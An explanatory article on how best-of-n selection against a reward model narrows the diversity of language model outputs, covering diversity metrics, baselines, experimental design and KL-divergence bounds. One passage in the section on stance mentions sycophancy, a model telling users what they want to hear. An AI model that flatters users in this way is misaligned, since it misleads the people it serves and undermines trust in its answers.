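# Loss of output diversity in best-of-n selection with large sample pools

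## Best-of-n selection and the two kinds of output diversity

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A program sends the same prompt to the model n times, a second model scores each response, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Some engineers call this reranking or rejection sampling, but Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reserves the second term for a procedure that then trains the model on the highest-scoring responses. Lambert notes that related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes best-of-n as widely used.

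Best-of-n selection may reduce output diversity because it discards all but one of n responses. Chat models are already often criticized for repetitive output. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* recalls the "infamous observation" that ChatGPT seemed to have only a handful of jokes. That complaint concerns training rather than selection, since no one was picking the jokes from a pool.

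### From one prompt to one answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far. To write a response, a program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore differ from the first word. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At low temperature the program nearly always takes the most likely token, and at high temperature it takes unlikely ones more often. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that such settings change the distribution of responses. Two pools sampled from the same model at different temperatures therefore come from different distributions. Here, "base policy" means the language model that generates the pool, at the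 settings the experimenter fixed, before any selection.

The pool is the set of n responses to one prompt. Each response is drawn independently, so a server with enough capacity can generate them all at once. The comparison begins only after all of them are finished.

The scores come from a reward model, which developers build out of human comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers then take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjust the whole until the responses that annotators chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The usual recipe, as Lambert sets it out, rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for contests between pairs. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is

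P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training raises the probability that this formula gives to the annotators' actual choices, by minimizing the average negative logarithm of that probability. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every response's score would not change any prediction. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) conclude from this in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that raw scores are not comparable across prompts. A recipe that scores 2.0 is not necessarily better than a legal answer that scores 1.0. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

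Here is an invented pool of four. The prompt is "Should I learn Python or JavaScript first?"

| Response | Layout | Opening words | Recommendation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bulleted list | "Great question!" | Python | 1.9 |
| B | Two paragraphs | "It depends what you want to build." | None | 0.4 |
| C | Bulleted list | "Short answer: JavaScript." | JavaScript | 1.2 |
| D | One sentence | "Python, no contest." | Python | −0.3 |

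Best-of-4 returns response A. By the formula, an annotator would prefer A to D about 90 percent of the time, but A to C only about 67 percent. About a third of annotators would therefore prefer C, which recommends JavaScript to the beginner. The user sees only A, so they don't learn of this disagreement, and they would have seen the same answer if C had scored −5. A second run would draw four new responses, and its winner might be quite different.

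### Proxy reward and true quality

The score that decides the winner is the proxy reward. It stands in for true quality, which is how good the response really is by the standard the score is meant to track. The two differ because nobody can measure true quality directly. In the setup of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, developers never observe the reward that encodes human preferences and have only an estimate fitted to a finite number of comparisons. The estimate can be rough even on data similar to what it was fitted to. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, built a reward model from a set of about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. It agreed with the human choice on 75.8 percent of comparisons of the same sort. No model could have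 reached 100 percent, since annotators disagree among themselves, but the remaining gap still leaves plenty of room for responses whose scores overstate their quality.

A larger pool is more likely to contain a response whose score overstates its quality, and best-of-n will return that response if its score is the highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, connect this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use "overoptimization" to mean optimizing a learned score so hard that the true objective suffers. Aouad and colleagues define it as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward, but here the term also covers selection that raises proxy reward while true quality stalls. A large pool does not always lead to overoptimization. According to *Tail Competition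 Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), the outcome for verifiable problems depends a good deal on whether right or wrong answers dominate at the very top of the score range.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. With overoptimization, the score improves on new prompts too, but it is an imperfect measure of the intended goal.

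True quality can't be measured directly, so experimenters often use a substitute. Gao and colleagues replaced human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. This lets them measure both the proxy score and the gold score for as many responses as they like. However, "true quality" in such experiments is another reward model's score, and that model may overrate the same things as the proxy.

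### Per-prompt and across-prompt diversity

"The outputs have become less diverse" can mean two things, and Kirk and colleagues keep them apart. Per-prompt diversity is how much the outputs differ when the same prompt runs again with fresh randomness. Across-prompt diversity is how much the outputs to different prompts differ, taking one output from each. (Their own terms are per-input and across-input.) Write D for any measure of how varied a set of texts is, O_i for the set of outputs collected from repeated runs of prompt i, and o_i for the first output in that set. Then, over m prompts,

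per-prompt diversity = (1/m) · [D(O_1) + … + D(O_m)]

across-prompt diversity = D({o_1, …, o_m}).

Kirk and colleagues used 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. The choice of diversity measure D matters a great deal, because counting distinct word sequences and comparing meanings can give different results for the same texts.

In best-of-n, an "output" is the winner of a pool of n responses. Selection does not change the base policy, so the pool stays as varied as that policy makes it, however large n becomes. The set of winners across many pools may narrow, however. Measuring this diversity for each prompt requires many responses, since 16 winners at n = 1,000 take 16,000 responses to a single prompt.

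A toy example shows how the two quantities can diverge. Suppose we run each of four prompts four times and record only the layout of each output. The first column shows the base policy without selection. In the second, selection favors whichever layout suits the prompt, and in the third, it favors bullets for every prompt.

| Prompt | No selection | Favored layout depends on the prompt | Bullets favored everywhere |
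|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake recipe | steps, prose, bullets, table | steps, all four runs | bullets, all four runs |
| Condolence letter | prose, bullets, table, steps | prose, all four runs | bullets, all four runs |
| Packing list | bullets, table, steps, prose | bullets, all four runs | bullets, all four runs |
| Comparison of two phones | table, steps, prose, bullets | table, all four runs | bullets, all four runs |
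| *Distinct layouts per prompt* | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| *Distinct layouts across prompts* | 4 | 4 | 1 |

When the favored layout depends on the prompt, per-prompt diversity drops from four layouts to one, but across-prompt diversity does not change. Someone who asks for the recipe repeatedly gets numbered steps every time, while someone who reads one answer to each question sees as much variety as before. An experimenter who measured only across-prompt diversity would miss the per-prompt loss. When bullets are favored for every prompt, even a request for a condolence letter, both kinds of diversity fall.

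The two losses also affect different people. Low per-prompt diversity affects a user who asks for another idea and gets the same one again. It also affects thousands of users who ask the same question, since each triggers a separate run but all may receive the same answer. Regular readers notice low across-prompt diversity as a house style. Researchers sometimes call its extreme form mode collapse, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a bias toward text of one specific style even when the inputs differ.

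### Structure, phrasing and stance

The toy case covered only layout, but responses can also become similar in other ways. A response's structure includes its length, its headings, and whether it uses a list or paragraphs. Lambert prints answers from two versions of the same model to a question asking what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The version without preference training gives four paragraphs of prose. The version with it gives an introduction followed by numbered points under bold labels, then a list of applications and a list of challenges. The two answers contain much of the same information but have clearly different structures.

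Phrasing is the choice of words. The slides for *Understanding the Effects RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, a talk by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, show a narrow range of openings, all "Please help with", "Please help me" or "Please assist me", next to a wide range that also includes "I'm thinking" and "So what is". Real chat models have had stock openings too. Lambert lists "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model" among the common signs of overoptimization in early chat models.

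Stance is the position a response takes, such as which language to learn, whether a policy is wise, or whether the user is right. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) examines how preference training narrows a model's outputs, from the choice between two synonyms to the representation of social perspectives. The same kind of narrowing could affect either. It is harmless if every answer says "big" and never "large", but it matters much more if every answer to a contested political question gives the same opinion to a great many people.

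These attributes can vary independently. In the pool of four above, responses A and C share a layout but disagree on the recommendation, while A and D share only the recommendation. We can therefore infer little about opinions from a finding that selection makes layouts uniform. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also makes diversity of stance harder to measure. If a model always agrees with the user, users with opposite views receive opposite answers, and a count of the opinions expressed would show variety even though the model behaves the same way each time.

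A template, as the term is used here, is a recurring attribute of responses, such as a bulleted layout, a stock opening or a habit of agreeing. A template may make responses better, but if it raises their reward by more than the improvement justifies, selection can exploit the excess. Exploitation here means selection driven by that excess reward.

### How large a pool is large

The sample size n is usually in the tens. Kirk and colleagues used n = 16 as a fair balance between performance and compute, and wrote in 2023 that best-of-n generally required too much compute for practical use. For the related procedure of training on the selected responses, Lambert reports that successful implementations use 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

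Experiments use much larger pools. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with pools of up to 1,000, fitted a formula to the results, and tested it with pools of up to 60,000. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to make comparisons for training reward models. Pools this large are impractical for most products, because best-of-1,000 means generating and scoring a thousand responses to deliver one, and each additional response brings a smaller expected gain than the last. Gao and colleagues needed them to study how far one can safely optimize against a learned score. Here, "large" will mean hundreds of samples or more.

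The question is whether the winners grow more alike as n rises from one to the tens and then the thousands, in which of these respects, and whether this happens across repeated runs, across different prompts, or both. If they do, the cause is just as important. Numbered steps are a good way to write a recipe, so it is probably fine if every recipe uses them. Using bullets in every condolence letter is probably a fault, and a reward model that scores bullets too highly would explain it. The Python recommendation is harder to judge, because either language might serve a beginner equally well, and a slight but constant difference in score could still produce the same recommendation for nearly every beginner.

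## How uniformity is measured and what it is compared with

Both diversity formulas contain a quantity D, the variety of a set of texts, which researchers compute in many ways. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers for *Beyond One Output* and concluded that natural language has no agreed units of variation. One interviewee described stories about a boy and his pet in which the plots might differ but the boy was always Joe and the dog always Fido, and asked whether such stories count as similar. The answer depends on whether we compare names or plots. Every measure of diversity depends on a choice of this kind, and every one gives misleading results on some texts.

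### Word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens (this n has nothing to do with the size of the pool). The distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. Long texts get low scores, because every extra word adds to the total but only a new word adds to the number of different ones. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, corrected for this with expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD. They divide by the number of different tokens that random draws from the vocabulary would produce:

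EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) divides the number of different tokens in a set of texts by the number expected if the same total were drawn at random from the vocabulary. The old formula divides by the total number of tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, 10,000 random draws would give about 8,500 different ones, so a set of texts with 4,000 different tokens among 10,000 scores 0.47 instead of 0.40. When crowdworkers rated the diversity of ten dialogue systems, the rank correlation between score and rating rose from 0.42 with the old formula to 0.62 with EAD on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. EAD assumes that all tokens are equally likely, and on Twitter data it still fell as texts grew longer.

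Self-BLEU measures overlap between outputs. BLEU is a score from machine translation that counts how many word sequences a translation shares with reference translations. Self-BLEU scores each output as the translation, with all the others as references, and averages the scores, so a high value means low diversity. The computation required grows with the square of the number of outputs.

EAD and self-BLEU measure little besides differences in wording. "Start with Python" and "I'd pick Python as your first language" share only one word, so a set of such paraphrases would score as diverse even though every answer gives the same advice. Both scores can also miss a shared style. Sixteen bulleted lists about sixteen subjects have few word sequences in common, so a simple program that checks each response for bullets would detect the similarity better.

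### Meaning and contradiction

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For K outputs with vectors e_1 to e_K, the mean pairwise embedding distance is

D = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) · Σ cos(e_i, e_j), summed over all pairs i < j.

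Embedding distance detects paraphrases that word counts miss. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from a pretrained model with stories from a version trained further on reasoning traces. The further-trained model used more varied words, with EAD rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more similar, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

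The mean distance over all pairs doesn't show how the outputs group together. If sixteen outputs consist of two answers, each repeated eight times, and the two answers have nothing in common, the mean distance is 0.53. Sixteen distinct outputs that each lie 0.53 from every other have the same mean.

The Vendi score separates these cases. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, put the pairwise similarities into a K-by-K table, divide it by K and compute its eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_K. These are numbers that sum to 1 and describe how evenly the outputs spread over independent directions. The score is

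Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i · log λ_i).

The score is 1 when all K outputs are identical and K when no two have anything in common. The set made up of two groups of eight scores 2, and the set of sixteen equally spaced outputs scores 7.7.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items, varying the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over topics, and the distance between topics. They advise against using mean pairwise distance, which did worse than several alternatives, including the Vendi score. Its results also depended on the embedding model. With one model it detected evenness well but the number of topics poorly, and with another it detected both poorly. Their natural texts were single Wikipedia sentences, so the ranking may not hold for chat answers several paragraphs long. Agreement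 between a Vendi score and a mean distance computed from the same embeddings is weak confirmation, because both miss whatever the embedding model misses.

Comparing outputs by their embedding vectors is likely to miss some differences of opinion. "Learn Python before JavaScript" and "Learn JavaScript before Python" give opposite advice, but they share a topic and all their words, so their vectors may be close. Entailment-based diversity is meant to capture such differences. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of outputs, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average over both orders to get s_ij. NLI diversity is 1 minus the mean of s_ij. It is near 0 when the outputs imply each other, near 1 when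 they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when contradiction outweighs implication.

However, two stories can contradict each other without disagreeing, for example by giving the hero different ages. On questions about contested values, the reasoning model that Karouzos and colleagues tested scored above 1 even though its phrasing had converged, and they could not tell whether it was expressing several views or was incoherent. The classifiers are also unreliable on long answers because they learn from single sentences. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful NLI difference between models that differed clearly on EAD and embedding distance.

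### Labels and effective numbers

A person or a language model can also read each response and label what it recommends, which idea it uses or how it is laid out. This is the most direct way to measure stance. The effective number, exp(−Σ p · log p), summarizes the labels, where p is the share of responses with each label. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, and a value of 3 means that the responses are as varied as three equally common labels. The Vendi score equals the effective number when different labels count as wholly dissimilar.

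Here are two invented sets of sixteen answers to the beginner's question about programming languages.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 12 | 6 |
| JavaScript | 2 | 5 |
| Scratch | 1 | 5 |
| No recommendation | 1 | 0 |
| *Different labels* | 4 | 3 |
| *Effective number* | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| *Chance that two answers agree* | 56% | 29% |

In set A the shares are 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625. The entropy is 0.82, so the effective number of answers is exp(0.82), or about 2.3. Set B has fewer kinds of answer but a higher effective number, because no single answer dominates. The last row is the share of answer pairs with the same label, Σ f_v(f_v − 1) / (K(K − 1)), where f_v is the number of times label v occurs among K answers. Even for small sets of independent answers, this is an unbiased estimate of the probability that two people who ask the same question get the same recommendation.

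The number of different words and the evenness of their use can also move in opposite directions in real texts. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained the small language model GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds and compared word use at a fixed length of 13,000 words. The final texts had 24 percent fewer different words, but the chance that two randomly chosen words matched had fallen by almost half, which raised collision entropy, a measure based on that chance, by 0.91 bits. Rare words had disappeared, while the most common ones, mostly function words such as "the", made up a smaller share of the text.

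Count and collision entropy both belong to the Rényi entropies, a family whose "order" sets how much weight common items get. Order 0 counts types, order 1 is Shannon entropy, order 2 is collision entropy, and the infinite order depends only on the most common item. The same change can correctly be reported as a loss of diversity at order 0 and a gain at order 2. Srivastava recommends reporting several orders at a stated text length, along with a separate measure of quality. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) similarly extends the Vendi score to other orders. Srivastava's experiment concerned repeated training, so it doesn't predict what best-of-n does. But selection could well remove rare answers while evening out the common ones, or do the opposite, and a single number wouldn't show this.

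Labels require a definition of a meaningful difference, which depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) looks for different solution strategies in answers to a math problem and different plots or settings in stories. The researchers asked 11 people whether the responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. The rank correlation with the majority vote was 0.63 for a vocabulary measure, 0.78 for an embedding measure, and 0.90 to 0.94 for language models prompted with the task's definition. For advice and opinions, these models matched the majority on all 15 pairs. For creative writing, they scored between 0.67 and 0.87, which is not clearly better than the embedding measure's 0.79.

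### A threshold without a baseline

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what score to expect, as the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* shows. In that paper, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 percent of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto word for word. For comparison, pairs of responses drawn at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

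The baseline of 0.1 comes from randomly paired responses, which nearly always answer different requests, so a similarity of 0.8 looks extreme beside it. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, note that such a pair might combine a blurb for an invented religion with a prediction about extra oxygen in the air. Any writer who keeps to the subject would exceed that baseline. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* itself describes the random pairs as "not a matched baseline".

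In their September 2026 reanalysis, Schaeffer and colleagues made the comparison stricter by using responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They took responses from 43 of the original models and separated the ideas using language-model labels for 15 prompts and embedding clusters for 50.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
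|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | – | 61% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt. But the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* still exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. (The 61 percent comes from a sampling method meant to increase diversity, and the figure for ordinary sampling is at least as high.) Repeated ideas could explain the difference, because the stricter comparison excludes them. That comparison may also be too strict, since any house style the models share would make their different ideas more similar as well. Responses from people would help to settle this, but Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that language models had written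 most of the submissions to their small pilot.

Their labels show the uniformity more clearly than the threshold does. They collected 750 new responses from 15 models to "Write a metaphor about time", and 80.5 percent compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups, rivers and weavers, but weavers appeared in only 13.6 percent of the new responses, behind sculptors and pickpockets. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but this includes 132 responses that offered several metaphors. Counting only the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor raises the river's share to 85.1 percent and lowers the effective number to 1.86, less than a third of the original figure.

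A claim about uniformity needs to name its baseline. Even a share of 80.5 percent does not prove that models are less varied than people, because people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. The Vendi score needs a baseline too. If sixteen responses express sixteen different ideas but every pair has a similarity of 0.7, the score is 3.9 rather than 16.

The obvious baseline for best-of-n is the base policy's responses to the same prompts, which are the winners at n = 1. These share the topic, the model and most of the style of the winners at n = 1,000, so a difference between the two sets measures the effect of selection. Testing whether the winners are less varied than human answers would require a human baseline.

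The comparison with n = 1 does not hold length fixed. If a reward model favors long answers, the winners grow longer as n rises, and most diversity measures change with length. Kirk and colleagues met a similar problem when they compared instruction-following models before and after RLHF. They saw no meaningful differences in diversity and suspected that their measures suited only short outputs. Srivastava cuts all texts to the same number of words, but in chat answers this may remove a recommendation at the end. Experimenters can also check whether diversity and length change together. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for originality, the median length ranged from 0.74 to 3.01 times the usual. The prompt with the largest gain in diversity produced the shortest responses, so length could not explain the gain. Experimenters should report how much length varies before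 correcting for it, because length is also part of a response's structure and the correction may hide a real loss of variety.

### Sampling winners at large n

Measuring within-prompt diversity with sixteen independent winners at n = 1,000 requires 16,000 responses per prompt, or 8 million over the 500 prompts that Kirk and colleagues used. Measuring across-prompt diversity requires only one pool per prompt, or 500,000 responses in total. Kirk and colleagues' main results for best-of-16 cover only across-prompt diversity.

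Generating one pool of M responses and repeatedly selecting the best of n drawn from it saves money. Jacobson and colleagues simulate best-of-n in this way, drawing without replacement. The response ranked k-th from the bottom is selected exactly when the draw includes it and the other n − 1 responses come from the k − 1 ranked below it. The chance of this is C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the top response, this is n/M. If q = n/M, the second-best response is selected with a chance of about q(1 − q), the third-best with about q(1 − q)², and so on. Two separate draws from a large pool therefore select the very same response with a chance of about q / (2 − q).

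| Shared pool (n = 1,000) | Chance that the top response wins | Chance that two selections coincide |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 33% |
| 4,000 | 25% | 14% |
| 16,000 | 6% | 3% |

These coincidences don't depend on how the reward model ranks responses. They would occur even if the scores were random, in which case truly independent selections would be exactly as diverse as the base policy. An experimenter who used a shared pool of 2,000 could mistake them for a collapse in diversity. The average score would not reveal the problem, because the winner's average rank, as a fraction of the pool, is n/(n + 1) whatever the pool size.

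Subsampling is still useful if the groups do not overlap. A lemma in *OrderGrad* (2026) shows that a random subset of a pool of independent responses, chosen without regard to their content, is statistically equivalent to the same number of fresh responses. We can therefore draw 2n responses at random, split them into two groups of n and compare the two winners as if they came from independent best-of-n selections. Averaging over many such splits gives an unbiased estimate of any pairwise measure, such as embedding distance or the chance that two users get the same recommendation. A pool of 2,000 is just enough for n = 1,000, but the estimate then depends on a few top responses and is very noisy. Both groups must be drawn without replacement. As *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) explains for the expected maximum, drawing with replacement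 biases the estimate downward.

A sound experiment would fix the base policy, its temperature and the reward model, then generate and score 16,000 responses for each prompt. Splitting each prompt's responses into disjoint groups of n = 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and taking the highest-scoring response from each group gives the winners for each n. Measures of a whole set, such as EAD or the Vendi score, should compare sixteen winners at every n, because these scores also depend on the number of outputs. Selecting with random scores instead of the reward model's provides a control, since any narrowing this produces must come from the method. The prompts should include some with one right answer and some with many good ones. The margin of error should reflect the number of prompts, because splitting the same pool thousands of times adds no evidence about other prompts.

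Labeling the winners takes less work than generating them. At n = 1,000, the top 48 of 16,000 responses account for about 95 percent of wins, so annotators can read those and skip nearly all the rest.

The experiment also needs a measure of quality separate from the scores that picked the winners. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies judges whose scores for the same response vary from one reading to the next. A response may win partly through a lucky score, so reusing that score can overstate how good the winner is. A fresh score from the same judge removes the luck but not the judge's consistent biases. If the judge always overrates bullet points, only human ratings or a judge without that bias can show whether the bulleted winners are better answers.

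## How much variety selection can remove

Best-of-n can only return a response that the base policy sampled, so a response that the base policy almost never writes will seldom win, however highly the reward model scores it. This limits how far selection can narrow the range of winning responses. The limit does a lot to preserve variety in wording but very little to preserve variety in layout or opinion.

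### A factor of n

Let p be the probability that the base policy produces a particular response y in a single draw. For any given draw, the probability that it is y and that best-of-n selects it is at most p. Best-of-n selects only one of the n draws, so the probability that it returns y is the sum of these n probabilities, which is at most n · p.

This argument doesn't depend on the reward model, so the bound holds for any scores and any way of breaking ties. Sriraman and Block prove the bound by summing over all possible pools, and use it to show that selection magnifies the reward model's ranking errors at most n-fold.

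Only responses near the top of the score range gain anything like a factor of n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact probabilities for the case where different responses always have different scores. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which has probability F^n. Therefore

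P(best-of-n returns y) = F^n − G^n.

Best-of-n returns a rare response with probability roughly p · n · F^(n−1), where p is the chance of drawing it in a single sample and F is the fraction of samples that score below it. At n = 16, a response at the 99th percentile of scores becomes about 14 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile about 3 times as likely, and one at the median about 2,000 times less likely. Responses become more likely only above the 83rd percentile at n = 16 and the 99.3rd at n = 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a formula for the most probability that selection can shift from some responses to others, which is 78 percent at n = 16 and 99 percent at n = 1,000.

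### Distance from the base policy

Researchers usually summarize this shift as a KL divergence. Selection changes each winner's probability by some factor, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over all winners. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that every response is very rare and no two scores tie. The factor then depends only on the response's rank u, the share of base-policy responses that it beats. The ranks of single draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the rank of the winner has density n · u^(n−1). The average of log u over winners is −1/n, so

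KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000, so going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats. Gao and colleagues calculated their KL distances as if the formula were exact, which was common at the time.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. It overestimates the divergence when responses repeat. A pool of 100 replies to "What is the capital of France?" might contain "Paris" ninety times. The derivation assumes these are ninety different responses with different scores, but choosing among identical copies changes nothing. If a model has only two possible outputs, both equally likely, the true KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, although the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter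 Gemma model the question about France, the formula was already well above the true value when n was about 20. Mroueh extended the upper bound to tied scores and infinitely many responses.

The size of the error depends on how often the base policy gives the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1) · Σp², where p is the base probability of a response and the sum runs over all responses. Since Σp² is the chance that two draws are identical and a pool contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, this bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs in the pool, which an experimenter can estimate by counting duplicates. Long chat answers seldom repeat word for word, so the formula is probably close for them. But if the highest-scoring response has base probability ε and n · ε is large, the overshoot is at least about log(n · ε), which grows without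 limit as n increases.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the base policy's scores can be rescaled to spread evenly between 0 and 1, which rules out repeated answers. That is reasonable for essays but not for one-word answers. If experimenters record the base probability ε of each winner, they can use a different upper bound, derived by Beirami and colleagues: the average of log([1 − (1 − ε)^n] / ε). This bound levels off when answers repeat, but it is about 1 nat too high for long responses.

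### A prompt with five possible answers

The KL divergence may be a poor guide to variety, as one of Beirami and colleagues' examples shows. A prompt has five possible answers. The highest-scoring one has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The exact probabilities give the following values, where the effective number is the earlier measure of variety applied to the winners.

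| n | Share won by the rare best answer | KL by the formula (nats) | True KL (nats) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.2 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10.5 | 9.2 | 1.0 |

Almost all the variety is gone by n = 16, because the second-best answer wins 99 percent of the time. Variety rises again as n approaches 10,000, because the best answer, which is rare, appears in some pools and wins there. Variety disappears once nearly every pool contains the rare answer. More selection can therefore increase variety over some range of n, and an experiment that compared only n = 16 with n = 10,000 would show more varied winners from the larger pools.

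The true KL divergence ends at 9.2 nats, although the base policy had only 1.4 nats of entropy to lose. KL measures how unusual the winners are for the base policy, not how much they resemble each other. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that variety survives either, since 1.3 nats was enough to remove nearly all of it here. Gao and colleagues similarly note that tiny but well-aimed changes to a model can alter its behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

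### The ceiling on an attribute

The same reasoning applies to a template, such as a bulleted layout. If a share p of the base policy's responses to a prompt have the template, a pool of n contains none of them with probability (1 − p)^n, and in that case the winner can't have it either. The template's share of winners is therefore at most

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Base rate of the template | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
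|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |

A template reaches this ceiling only if every response that has it outscores every response that lacks it. Most templates will fall short by an amount that depends on how much they raise the reward model's score. But at large n the ceiling is high even for rare templates, so a layout that the base policy uses once in a hundred responses could appear in nearly every answer that users see.

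Selection can also nearly eliminate common attributes. If the reward model ranks every response with some attribute below every response without it, the winner has the attribute only when all n draws have it. This happens with probability p^n, where p is the share of base responses with the attribute. An attribute found in 90 percent of base responses could fall to 19 percent of winners at n = 16, and to about 3 in 100,000 at n = 100.

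The ceiling applies to each prompt separately, which matters for across-prompt diversity. Suppose the base policy uses bullet points in half its responses to 2 percent of prompts and never on the rest. Its overall rate is 1 percent, and selection can raise this only to 2 percent, even at n = 1,000. If the base policy instead used bullet points 1 percent of the time on every prompt, selection at the same n could put them in almost every response. So a single template can dominate across prompts only if the base policy uses it at least occasionally on most of them.

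### Why the wording still varies

Exact wording has far more variety to lose. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures a model's "branching factor", the effective number of tokens it chooses among at each step. The logarithm of the branching factor is the entropy per token. On science and mathematics questions, the chat model Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a branching factor of 1.28, or about 0.25 nats per token. At that rate, a 400-token response carries about 100 nats. In story writing, preference-trained models had a branching factor of 2.17, which gives 100 nats in about 130 tokens.

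An entropy of 100 nats, an illustrative figure for a long answer, corresponds to about 10^43 equally likely texts. Best-of-1,000 can make a text at most 1,000 times as likely, so the probability that two runs return the same text would be below 1 in 10^40.

An attribute such as stance carries much less entropy. In set A of the earlier programming-language example, the recommendation had an entropy of 0.82 nats. The entropy of the full text is the entropy of the recommendation plus the average entropy that remains once we know the recommendation. Selection could therefore remove all 0.82 nats and still leave about 99 nats of variation in the wording. Users would then get the same advice in different words each time. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) warns of a related confusion in work on factual errors, where token-level uncertainty mixes uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about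 how to phrase it.

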